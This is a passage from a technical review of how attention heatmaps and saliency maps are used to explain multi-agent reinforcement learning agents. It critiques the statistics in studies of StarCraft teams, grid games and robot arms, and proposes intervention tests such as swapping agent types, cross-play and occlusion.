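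The most helpful missing control would be to stage the same view at dozens of places within the upper-right quarter, where the type B agent should yield every time. Each quarter has well over a hundred cells, so there is room to do this. If the type C agent's weight stays between, say, 0.125 and 0.131 across these places, then 0.106 in the other quarter stands out. If it ranges from 0.10 to 0.15, the difference of 0.022 is just scatter. One position in each quarter is not enough to tell these cases apart.

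Testing more positions would also show whether the type B agent's behaviour follows the boundaries in the reward rules. The researchers' explanation is that the type C agent can score in one quarter of the map and not in the other. If they are right, the type B agent's behaviour should depend on which quarter the scene is in as the whole scene is moved step by step downwards or to the left from the upper-right quarter. The results from two positions fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a policy that yields near one particular wall, or that grows gradually less cautious towards the bottom of the map.

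The four agent types would allow an even sharper test. A type D agent is the mirror image of a type C agent, since it can score in the lower-left quarter and not in the upper-right. If the type B agent really distinguishes rivals from bystanders, it should yield to type C and ignore type D in the upper-right quarter, and do the reverse in the lower-left. A policy that is simply more cautious in one quarter would treat both types alike in each place. (The test presupposes that an agent can tell the types apart by what it observes.)

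It would also address a possible problem with the lower-left scene. A type C agent earns nothing in the lower half of the map, so once it has learned its task it has little reason to go there. The type B agent may therefore rarely have met one in that quarter late in training. If so, its failure to yield may reflect a lack of practice more than what it has learned about who can score where. Type D agents do have reason to be in the lower-left quarter, so a type B agent must have met many of them there.

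The main weakness of Motokawa and Sugawara's demonstration is that it is qualitative. They acknowledge this, writing that the lack of a quantitative evaluation "may be fatal in critical applications, such as self-driving systems". They planned to measure next how transparent the heatmaps make an agent's decisions.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies single agents, could serve as a model for such an examination. It measures attention across controlled conditions, relates the measurements to the agent's behaviour and repeats them with other saliency methods. The comparison of matched scenes lacks this last step. If gradients or occlusion also gave the type C agent a larger role in the upper-right quarter than in the lower-left, the case would no longer rest only on how one layer distributes its weights.

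### Extensions of the method

Later in 2023, Motokawa and Sugawara also published *eDA3-X*, an extension of DA3-X for the object collection game. It distinguishes standard, positional and class attention, and analyzes positional attention for each input channel. An agent's view consists of several channels, which are grids of the same size laid on top of one another, so this analysis is finer than one weight per cell. This is a sensible direction for studying coordination, because the 2023 matched scenes leave much unexplained about why a teammate's cell has its particular weight. The condition plays a smaller part here than in DA6-X, since the experiments compare agents with local and relative observations and two learning algorithms.

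*Enhanced Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is the direct successor to DA6-X. Motokawa and Sugawara presented it at a neural-network conference in 2025, according to the *Yoshinari Motokawa* page in the dblp bibliography. The same page lists two papers from 2024 and 2025 with Gentoku Nakasone and others, whose titles concern retraining agents through "strategic directives" and making them controllable with "destination channels". Their aim is to direct what a team does, which is a practical test of any account of the team's behaviour.

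## Attention patterns across episodes, roles and training runs

Some studies record trained agents' attention during normal play rather than in staged scenes, either over single episodes or averaged over many episodes and several training runs. These recordings include situations that researchers might not have thought to stage, but they lack the controls of matched scenes.

### One battle in six moments

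*STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) describes one episode in detail. Each agent controls one unit in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of battles based on a strategy game. In the "3m" task, three marines face three enemy marines. The agents learn from recorded games, partly by estimating future reward and partly by imitating the recorded actions.

Each agent's input has eight tokens: one for the agent itself, two for allies, three for enemies and two "history tokens" that carry memory from earlier steps. An equal share of attention is therefore 1/8, or 0.125. A heatmap is an 8 × 8 grid, with a row for each token that gathers information and a column for each token it gathers from.

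At step 0, all three agents give most weight to their own tokens. By step 4, agents 0 and 2 have met the enemy and shifted their weight to the enemy tokens, while agent 1 still favours itself and its history. At step 8, all three give high weight to enemies, and agents 1 and 2 also give high weight to agent 0, which has little health left. By step 9, agent 0 has retreated and its history tokens stand out. At step 14, agent 1 is close to death, and agents 0 and 1 give each other high weight while the team fires on two enemies. By step 21, agent 1 is dead and the two survivors concentrate their fire on one enemy.

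Jeon and colleagues write that agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 0 at step 8 "to protect the weakened ally", but the heatmap doesn't show why they attend to it. An ally's low health is useful information for other reasons too, such as that the team is about to lose a third of its firepower. Nothing in the episode shows which explanation is correct.

The same figure includes heatmaps from HiSSD, an earlier method with a single attention layer. Its weights stay nearly uniform throughout the battle, which Jeon and colleagues interpret as a failure to prioritise critical tokens. But in their results, HiSSD and STAIRS-Former both win 99.4% of 3m battles after training on expert recordings. With recordings of weaker play, STAIRS-Former leads by 84.4% to 65.0%. Agents with nearly uniform attention can therefore win almost every battle in this task, and even uniform weights pass on every token's value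 vector.

A heatmap can be flat where attention matters most. *CoFlow* (2026) describes a method for teams that learn from recorded data, with a gate that turns attention between agents up or down. In Spread, a task where agents have to cover separate landmarks, the attention weights are close to uniform. Yet attention brings its largest gains in this task, and the agents cluster on the same landmark when the gate is nearly closed. The same architecture produces strongly patterned weights in a StarCraft task with two kinds of unit, Stalkers and Zealots. The weights there form one block for each kind, although the inputs do not label the unit types.

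### What one episode leaves open

Jeon and colleagues also describe a second 3m battle, which runs almost identically to the first until step 4. At step 8, all three agents concentrate on the same enemy and soon kill it. Agent 0, which retreated in the first battle, stays in the fight and dies at step 12.

An account of a conditional strategy should explain this difference by specifying when the weakest unit retreats and when it stays. Two episodes aren't enough to determine this, because by step 8 they may differ in the position and health of every unit on the map. The heatmaps differ as well, but that is to be expected whatever the reason for the retreat.

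Jeon and colleagues average their heatmaps over whole episodes in three families of tasks, and report that the emphasis on particular tokens becomes less pronounced. These averages mix retreats with attacks, so it would be more informative to sort the moments by what the agent did next. For example, one could collect a few hundred battles, pick out every moment when the weakest unit is under fire, and compare the moments that lead to a retreat with those that don't.

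The episodes chosen as examples also tend to be ones whose attention patterns make sense, but *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) openly reports a detail that doesn't fit. It follows one of five agents in a navigation task at three moments. While the agent is out of contact, its attention weights on the others are equal. The weights rise for agent 3 when that agent comes into range, and later for agents 1 and 4. At the third moment, however, agent 2 also has a fairly large weight, although it has no connection to the agent being followed.

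A single frame is even weaker evidence. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) shows a battle of five marines against six in which agents 1 and 4 have high attention weights and stand together on the map. Five units form ten pairs, so a pair picked out by weights unrelated to position would match the closest pair in about one frame in ten. The attention layer also belongs to the critic, as in Iqbal and Sha's work, and groups agents that should share credit for a reward.

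### Games with a known solution

Nobody knows what the right heatmap would look like in StarCraft. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) studies games simple enough that we can at least say what information the agents need.

In their "Top-K" game, each of six agents receives a private random number between 0 and 1, and all decide at the same moment whether to act. The team earns 1 if the two agents with the highest numbers act and nobody else does. Otherwise it loses 1. If the agents can't share information, a sensible rule is to act on any number above 2/3. The team then succeeds when exactly two numbers exceed 2/3, which has probability

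$$\binom{6}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 = 0.329$$

Gupta and colleagues' network, which passes information between agents before they act, succeeds 95.7% of the time. The other methods they tested succeed between 23.2% and 45.0% of the time.

Each token in this network is a pair of an agent and an action, so the six agents have two tokens each. Whether an agent should act depends on how many of the other five have higher numbers, so information has to flow from every agent to every other. The heatmaps from the end of training are consistent with this. Some heads compare an agent's two options, while others link the "act" tokens of different agents. Averaged over heads, each "act" token attends to the "act" tokens of many other agents. When Gupta and colleagues removed all links between agents, performance fell to about the level of independent agents.

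This check has some value, but it is easy to pass. Ten of the twelve tokens belong to other agents, so uniform attention would give them 83% of the weight. The collapse is also unsurprising, because an agent's number can reach its teammates only through the links. It confirms that the agents need the links, but not that the pattern of weights on them matters.

A second version of the game subtracts 0.5 when two agents whose numbers differ by less than 0.1 both act. In this version, several heads strongly weight links from one agent's "act" token to other agents' "don't act" tokens. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the network modelling which actions conflict.

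The rules of the game make that interpretation doubtful. Even if the two highest numbers are close, the team earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when those two agents act, and at most −1 for anything else. A perfect team would therefore act the same way with or without the penalty. Both of an agent's tokens also carry the same private number, so attention to either one can convey it. The two patterns may be different ways of learning the same behaviour, and they might differ just as much between two training runs on the same game.

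The game could support a better test. An agent with 0.7 should act if only one teammate has a higher number, but not if a second teammate's number rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A researcher could change that second teammate's number thousands of times and record whether the attention weights change along with the action.

### A matrix of roles

*Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), summarises attention by role and compares training runs. The main experiments use SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark with more randomness. Each team of three has a Strike unit for ranged damage, a Vanguard for the front line and a Support unit.

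The agent's own token supplies the query and the allies' tokens supply the keys and values. Every token includes a role label, so the attention score can depend directly on the pair of roles. Hong defines the role-routing matrix as

$$M_{\rho\sigma} = \frac{1}{|S_\sigma|}\sum_{j \in S_\sigma} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \text{where agent } i \text{ has role } \rho$$

Here $S_\sigma$ is the set of ally slots that hold a unit of role $\sigma$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight agent $i$ gives to slot $j$. The published matrix averages five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs after each entry:

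| Agent | Weight on Strike | Weight on Vanguard | Weight on Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| Support | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

Each agent has two allies, one in each of the other two roles, and the weights in each row sum to 1. The matrix therefore has only three independent weights, one per row.

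Because each row sums to 1, the weights also don't show how much allies matter overall. Allies, enemies and map zones go through separate attention computations, and the final layers receive the results together with the agent's own encoding. A Strike unit's row would still sum to 1 even if its final layers ignored its allies. Each role also has its own policy in this set-up, so a difference between two rows shows that two networks specialised differently, rather than that one network adapts to its role.

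A second measure, formation sensitivity, is closer to conditional behaviour. Hong places each agent in two fixed scenarios, one with its allies clustered near a landmark and one with them spread out, and takes the largest change in the weight of any ally slot $s$:

$$\Delta_{\max}^{(\rho)} = \max_s \left|a_s^{\text{clustered}} - a_s^{\text{spread}}\right|$$

The changes are 0.024 for Strike, 0.066 for Vanguard and 0.074 for Support. Like the DA6-X scenes, this compares weights under two controlled conditions, here in five separate runs. It doesn't include the agents' actions, so it can't show whether a change of 0.074 accompanies a change in behaviour.

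### Five networks compared

To find out what the attention layer and the role labels contribute, Hong trained five versions of the network, each with five seeds:

| Version | Attention | Role labels | Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full | yes | yes | one per role | 0.794 ± 0.033 |
| 2. No attention among allies | only from the agent to its allies | yes | one per role | 0.656 ± 0.104 |
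| 3. Plain network with labels | no | yes | one per role | 0.480 ± 0.155 |
| 4. No labels | yes | no | shared by all roles | 0.654 ± 0.087 |
| 5. Plain network | no | no | one per role | 0.464 ± 0.049 |

In the full network, the allies' tokens first exchange information with each other, and then the agent gathers information from them. Version 2 skips the first step.

Attention helps in these small battles, where version 1's win rate is 31.4 percentage points higher than version 3's. Labels alone make almost no difference to a plain network (versions 3 and 5). Version 4's win rate is 14.0 points lower than version 1's, but Hong treats this as an upper bound on what the labels contribute, because version 4 both lacks labels and has its agents share a single policy. Hong also cautions that removing a component in version 2 changes the size of the network. Part of the 31.4-point gap may come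 from how the plain network handles empty ally slots, which the full network masks out. Filling those slots with random noise instead of zeros raised the plain network's win rate by 10.7 points, about a third of the gap.

The advantage shrinks in larger battles. With six units a side, the full network wins 38.0% of its battles and the plain one with labels wins 36.3%. With nine a side, the rates are 11.0% and 6.0%, and Hong claims no significant difference at either size. A full network that trained on three-a-side battles and then played nine a side without further training won 22.4%.

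Hong emphasises that the attention pattern persists at nine a side, although the advantage in win rate does not, and considers the pattern the more robust result. But if similar patterns accompany a win rate of 0.79 in one setting and 0.11 in another, they probably have little to do with what makes a team win.

### Where the figure of 0.246 comes from

Hong's main result is that attention produces routing 4.5 times as concentrated as a plain network's. The workshop poster defines concentration as the standard deviation of the off-diagonal matrix entries. The full network scores 0.246. The plain network has no attention weights, so Hong built a substitute matrix from gradients, which scores 0.055.

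The published matrix does not look that concentrated. Its rows differ from an even split by 0.027, 0.065 and 0.133, so the standard deviation of the six entries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.027^2 + 0.065^2 + 0.133^2}{3}} = 0.087$$

The value of 0.246 is an average over separate runs, but the runs differ too little for averaging to explain it. Strong patterns in individual runs could partly cancel in the averaged matrix if they pointed in different directions. However, given the standard deviations in the matrix, the average concentration of the individual runs can be at most about 0.21.

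Hong's figure of 0.246 exactly matches the standard deviation over all nine cells of the averaged matrix, including the three diagonal cells, which are zero by construction. If Hong calculated it this way, nearly all of the figure comes from those zeros. The standard deviation would be 0.236 even if every agent split its attention evenly between its two allies.

The plain network's 0.055 can't come from the same calculation, because any matrix with zeros on the diagonal and rows that sum to 1 scores at least 0.236. The ratio of 4.5 thus seems to compare two different quantities. Under the poster's definition, the full network scores 0.087. If the 0.055 also follows that definition, the ratio is 1.6. Hong also reports that two other measures rank the networks in the same order, but a ranking doesn't show how large the difference is.

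By the same arithmetic, version 2's reported score of 0.286 corresponds to about 0.20 off the diagonal, more than twice the full network's value. Version 2 therefore has stronger preferences than the full network, but it wins less often.

### Four predictions

Before comparing roles, Hong made four predictions based on each role's purpose. For example, a Strike unit should benefit most from Support, and a Vanguard should react most to changes in formation.

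| Prediction | Result | Hong's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is at least twice as concentrated as the plain network's gradients | 0.246 against 0.055 | holds |
| Removing labels costs more than 5 points | 14.0 points | holds |
| Vanguard is the most sensitive to formation | Vanguard 0.066, Support 0.074 | tied |
| Strike gives more weight to Support than to Vanguard | 4 of 5 runs, at both three and nine a side | holds |

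The first conclusion depends on the doubtful ratio, and the second depends on a comparison that also changes whether the agents share a policy. The third is a fair description because the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

The fourth prediction is the most interesting, because it concerns which ally an agent favours. If a coin toss decided the favourite in each run, at least four of five runs would match the prediction 19% of the time. The nine-a-side runs strengthen the case somewhat, as the probability of eight or more matches in ten is about 5%. However, version 2 reversed the preference, with Strike favouring Vanguard in four of five runs, with average weights of 0.751 and 0.249. Hong suggests that the attention among allies influences which pair of roles the network settles on. With only five runs of each version, chance could also have produced the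 reversal.

### Comparing attention with occlusion

Attention weights and gradients are different kinds of quantity, so Hong also used occlusion, which works for both networks. Hong zeroed one ally's token at a time and measured how much the action probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the full network, the correlation between this measure and the attention weights was 0.976 when each row was scaled to sum to 1, and 0.655 without the scaling.

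The correlation of 0.976 is weaker evidence than it appears that the weights reflect influence. A row with two allies has only one free number after scaling, so the correlation in the averaged matrix would rest on three pairs of numbers. The evidence would be weaker still if the calculation included the zeros on the diagonal, as the concentration score seems to. In that case, the published attention matrix would have a correlation of 0.96 with an occlusion matrix that gave every ally the same value. Even if the occlusion matrix had the two allies' attention values swapped in every row, the correlation would be 0.83.

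The unscaled figure is more informative about influence. Occlusion can show that one role depends heavily on its allies and another hardly at all, but scaling removes this difference. The drop from 0.976 to 0.655 suggests that the difference is large.

Occlusion also puts a limit on how much the allies' tokens matter. In a comparison at nine a side, the largest divergence was about 0.08 for the full network and 5.6 for the plain one. A divergence of 0.08 means the action probabilities moved by at most 0.2 on the scale $D$, which runs from 0 to 1. The plain network reacted much more strongly but erratically, and the slot with the largest effect varied from run to run.

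Hong presents the work as a measurement procedure and states that "attention weights are not causal explanations."

### Training runs that disagree

An earlier version of Hong's analysis, with three seeds, found that Strike favoured Vanguard, but the preference reversed with five seeds. If the five runs include the original three, at most one of those three can have favoured Vanguard, and that run alone determined the direction of the average. Hong concludes on the poster that "a 3-seed routing claim is not a claim". The results for six a side and for a second environment, a grid game, still rest on three seeds each.

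Five runs are also too few to be reliable. If each run picked its favourite from two options at random, at least four of the five would agree 37.5% of the time. Reporting each run separately would be more informative than reporting the average. Vanguard's average weight on Strike is 0.565, with a standard deviation of 0.203. With that much spread, at least one of the five runs must have favoured Support, even though the average favours Strike.

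Despite these disagreements, the five runs of the full network won at similar rates, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The agents may have learned different conventions that work equally well, or the weights on allies may affect their play so little that the weights can vary from run to run.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs, can distinguish these possibilities when heatmaps can't. Agents that depend on a convention specific to their own run do worse with partners from another. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes cross-play as the usual test of whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

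*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applies the test to simulated drivers from five seeds, comparing their success with partners from the same seed and from different seeds. It finds no sign that the drivers rely on fragile conventions of their own, and attributes this to training that starts from a policy imitating human drivers and keeps later versions close to it.

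Researchers could run the same test on Hong's agents by taking a Vanguard from a run where it favours Strike and placing it in a team from a run where Vanguard favours Support. If the mixed team still won about 79% of its battles, the difference in attention would matter little for coordination. If it won far fewer, the two runs would have learned incompatible ways of playing, and further tests would be needed to find out whether the difference in attention contributed.

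## Saliency maps from gradients and occlusion

Gradients and occlusion, which Hong used for the plain network, score each input by its effect on the output, so they work on any policy, with or without an attention layer. But the researcher has to choose what to compare the scene with and which output to explain, and either choice can change the resulting map.

### What counts as an absent teammate

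Suppose an agent's score for moving right is

$$F(n, t) = n - 1.5\,nt$$

where $n$ is 1 if there is an object to the right and $t$ is 1 if a teammate stands beside it. The teammate matters only when there is an object to lose. With both present the score is −0.5, and the methods introduced earlier divide the credit in different ways:

| Method | Object | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, starting from an empty grid | 0.25 | −0.75 |
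| Integrated gradients, starting from the scene without the teammate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Occlusion of one input at a time | −0.5 | −1.5 |

All of these figures are correct. Depending on the comparison, the object counts slightly in favour of moving right, has no effect, or counts against it. The figures differ because of the term $-1.5\,nt$, which the object and the teammate produce together. Integrated gradients splits this term equally between them when the baseline is an empty grid, while occlusion attributes all of it to whichever input the researcher removes. A conditional strategy is the same kind of interaction, between a teammate and a condition, so the baseline matters more here than for an agent that reacts to teammates in the same way everywhere.

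Many implementations use an all-zero input as the default baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this choice "often pathological", because the straight line from zero to a real input begins outside the region that the training data cover. On a grid of zeros and ones, the all-zero view is at least a possible scene, an empty one. But halfway along the line, the cells that mark objects and teammates hold 0.5, a value the network never receives in training. Deleting the teammate outright avoids these intermediate values. The agent's position has no neutral value, since a pair of zeros is just another place on the map, so a researcher can only compare one position with another.

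Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of filler affects which saliency methods score well, even for a linear network. Setting input $j$ to zero changes the output by $w_j x_j$, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to $w_j$ alone, which favours the plain gradient. When they ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier, the order depended on the filler. Fillers that removed more information also took the images further from the training data, and the classifier assigned images made only of filler to object classes with high confidence. An agent's network will likewise output a move for a blank view, and that move may have little connection to how the agent plays.

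### Explaining the move or the value estimate

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, lists several choices that affect tests of this kind, including the output measured, the filler and the size of the altered patches. In reinforcement learning, there are different kinds of output to measure. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its outcomes (what reward follows) and its predictions (what reward it expects). They argue that earlier work often confused the three.

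Suppose an agent always takes the move with the highest estimated value, and without a teammate it values moving right at 5.0 and left at 4.5. If a teammate's arrival lowers both values by 1, the agent's expected reward falls by 1 and it still goes right. If the arrival lowers only the value of going right, to 4.4, the expected reward falls by just 0.5 but the agent goes left. A map of the value estimate would highlight the teammate twice as strongly in the first case, even though the teammate changes the agent's move only in the second. This is another reason to explain the margin between the values of the two moves.

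Beechey and colleagues' own method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For the score $F$ above, with 0 for an absent input, it gives 0.25 and −0.75, the same as integrated gradients from an empty grid. The method also needs a rule for features whose values are unknown. A common rule averages over the values they usually take given the known features, which replaces the actual teammate with a typical one. If a teammate nearly always stands near the object, this replacement changes little, and the map may show a low score for a teammate that the agent depends on.

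### Maps of four robot arms

*Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to teams of simulated robot arms. The arms learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but the question about coordination is the same. In the paper's method, CLS-DP, each arm has a network that condenses the arm's own camera image and a shared text instruction into a list of numbers, the "collaborative latent". During training, a second network that receives every arm's future movements shapes this list to carry information about what the whole team is about to do. The arm's policy receives the list along with the arm's recent images and joint positions, and the arms don't communicate while they work.

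Over six tasks with 100 episodes each, CLS-DP had an average success rate of 38%, compared with 9% for the same policy without the latent and 20% for the best centralised method.

The maps cover one of the six tasks, Take Photo, with one episode for each of two methods. Four arms must place an object, align a camera and press the shutter. With the latent, one arm's map highlights its own joints and gripper and those of its teammates throughout the episode. Without the latent, the highlights are sparse and stay on the arm itself, and the team misaligns the camera and drops it. Park and colleagues write that the patterns confirm "that coordination cues are well encoded".

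Take Photo is an odd task to base this on, because the latent helped least there. CLS-DP succeeded in 8 of 100 episodes, and the version without the latent succeeded in 3. If the two were equally good, 11 successes would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The CLS-DP maps also come from a successful episode, although most of its episodes on this task fail. If maps from the failures highlight the teammates just as strongly, then attention to teammates does not distinguish successful episodes from failed ones.

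Park and colleagues partly acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The version without the latent also fails to grab an object, a step that requires no coordination. So the latent seems to help an arm with its own job too, and the dropped camera may have had little to do with ignoring teammates.

Park and colleagues present the saliency maps as pictures but don't test them further. Removing the latent greatly lowers the success rates, but that doesn't show that the highlighted grippers guide the arm's movements. One could test this by painting a teammate's gripper out of the image, or halting the teammate halfway, and checking whether the arm waits. Lift Barrier and Camera Alignment would be better tasks for this test, since the latent raises success from 14% to 61% in the first and from 7% to 55% in the second.

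*Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into the policy instead of computing it afterwards. Its KFAI network represents the agent's states and actions as vectors and routes information between them, forming linear combinations that a reader can inspect. Li and colleagues modified several multi-agent algorithms this way, for both continuous and discrete actions, and report that the modified versions outperformed the originals in simulated tasks. They also evaluated the explanations on measures including sparsity (how few features an explanation relies on) and faithfulness.

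A linear combination has the advantage that its terms add up to the output. But if the routing depends on the state, the terms can show that a teammate contributes more in one scene than in another without showing why. KFAI also explains only the modified agents, which perform differently from the originals and so may act for different reasons.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

The case for checking saliency maps by experiment goes back to Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents playing Atari games. The 11 papers made 46 claims:

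| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring a region | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking an object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims rest on the assumption that a salient region is what the agent was focusing on. The 7% in the last column is the share of claims that anyone had tested, not the share that were true. Some claims could hardly be tested. One described a diver in the game Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues asked what observation could show that to be false.

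As a remedy, they proposed a template in which a claim names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. The claim then yields predictions about scenes in which those objects are different. To produce such scenes, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher edit the game's state. Editing the state avoids what they call distortion, where blurring or masking changes the pixels in a way the game never would. They also warned of "fat-hand" interventions, which alter something relevant besides the intended target.

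They drew up three hypotheses, one based on a popular idea from the literature, and tested them on agents they had trained. The popular idea concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, the tunnel becomes salient, and observers conclude that the agent is aiming at it. If the agent were aiming at the tunnel, sliding the whole wall sideways should move the saliency with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the saliency pattern.

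The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's play suffered to differing degrees, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as before. The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in the object-masking map were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one as insignificant, although its appendix gives very small p-values for three. I consider this a mixed result for the map. The score did matter to the agent, as the map indicated, but the map gave almost no indication of when play would suffer.

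The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become salient as they come close, so that the agent can avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blurring method gave somewhat higher scores to nearer enemies, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of the five and shrank to −0.13 for the other. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play probably produced the original correlation. Averages over episodes, like those in the studies of roles and battles, can be confounded in the same way.

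### Tests since 2019

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pong against the game's built-in opponent. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, and the agents had learned to use the paddle to locate the ball. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but the agents were not watching it in order to hit the ball past the opponent, as a reader might naturally assume.

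*HackAtari* (2024) concludes that saliency maps are not enough to detect such shortcuts and that researchers have to vary the game. An invisible opponent is unfamiliar to the agent, so a milder variation keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball approaches the agent. The agent's performance also drops in this variation.

Agents are so fragile, however, that a drop in performance can be hard to interpret. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and recruited 128 people for comparison. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. If almost any change can upset an agent, its failure after a change to the rival is little evidence that the rival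 in particular matters to it. The test needs controls in which things that supposedly don't matter are changed by a similar amount.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes such controls, and its maps did better. It adds up the saliency of each object over a set of scenes. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with the DQN or QR-DQN algorithm and about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. Recolouring the bricks ruined the play of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but did not harm the others, and recolouring a wall and the score display affected neither group. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents that could reach only one of them mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. Three other saliency methods reproduced the main patterns. These results show that a map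 can support a correct prediction, although the predictions compare whole groups of agents, which is easier than explaining one agent's move in one scene.

Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so even these tests are indirect. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) partly address this by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. They know exactly how the console turns a joystick movement into pixels, so they can check a gradient map against that process. So far they have demonstrated this only qualitatively, and the known mechanism is the console's, not that of an agent playing on it.

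All of these tests involve a single learner. Poupart and colleagues call for robust evaluation protocols for multi-agent systems too. Hong's occlusion check is a step toward this, but it compares two kinds of score without altering the scene to test an explanation.

### Putting "it yields because it sees the rival" to the test

Motokawa and Sugawara's type B agent, which leaves the near triangle to a type C agent in the upper-right quarter, suits Atrey and colleagues' template well. The salient object is the type C agent, the supposed knowledge is that this agent can score from the near triangle, and the behaviour is turning away. Each part leads to a prediction:

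| Change to the scene | Predicted move | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the type C agent | takes the near triangle | it always goes left here |
| Mirror the view from left to right | turns right, to the far triangle | it has a habit of going left when a teammate is near |
| Move the type C agent farther from the near triangle than the type B agent is | takes the near triangle | it yields to any teammate in view |
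| Replace the type C agent with a type D agent, which cannot score there | takes the near triangle | it is avoiding a collision |

Motokawa and Sugawara made the first change, and the result matched the prediction. The third could be a series of scenes that place the type C agent in each of the free cells (up to 46) in the 7 × 7 view. The fourth, the type D test suggested earlier, is the most informative because it keeps an agent in the way and changes only what that agent can gain. Removing the type C agent is a fat-hand intervention, since it removes a competitor and an obstacle at once.

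Atrey and colleagues expected saliency to stay the same when the tunnel moved, and treated a change as evidence against the explanation. But an agent could have learned to aim only at tunnels on one side of the screen, and its map would then change just as theirs did. If the explanation is a conditional strategy, saliency should change, so this part of the method needs revising. The researcher has to specify beforehand where the teammate's effect on the margin should be large and where it should vanish, because otherwise any map would fit the explanation.

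### When the other agents respond

The predictions in the table concern the next move, which one network computes in a single pass. Yielding usually takes several steps, and from the second step on, the other agents respond to the altered scene. This doesn't happen with the bricks in Breakout, which stay where the researcher puts them. If the researcher removes the type C agent from the grid and lets the game run, another agent that used to keep its distance may come for the near triangle, and the type B agent may yield to that one instead. The type B agent then gives up the triangle with or without the type C agent, so the type C agent appears not to have mattered.

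One way to prevent the other agents from responding is to replay their recorded actions from the original episode. However, they may then walk into a teammate that is no longer where it was in that episode, and the type B agent has little experience with partners that don't react to what happens around them. Letting every agent respond keeps the behaviour natural, but the result then measures the effect on the whole team. Running both versions gives a rough idea of how much of the change came through the teammates' responses.

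A researcher can also leave the environment unchanged and add a nonexistent type C agent only to the type B agent's observation. On the first move, this isolates the effect of that information on the type B agent's action. After that, the researcher has to decide how the nonexistent agent moves, and the real agents start to react to the detour it has caused.

Memory makes this harder. Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory, and agents with a partial view often need memory. If the type C agent disappears mid-episode, a type B agent with memory may still act as though it were close by, since teammates that vanish from a 7 × 7 view have usually walked out of it. Removing the type C agent from the start avoids this problem, but the other agents may then be in different places by the time the two triangles come into view.

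## When an attention weight measures influence

People usually read the brightest tokens in an attention heatmap as the ones that had the largest effect on the output. Since 2019, language model researchers have debated how far this is true, and many of their arguments also apply to trained agents. Conditional strategies add another difficulty, because a condition can change an agent's move while the attention weights on the scene stay almost the same.

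### From a weight to an effect

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token's contribution depends on both. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which the agent yields by going left.

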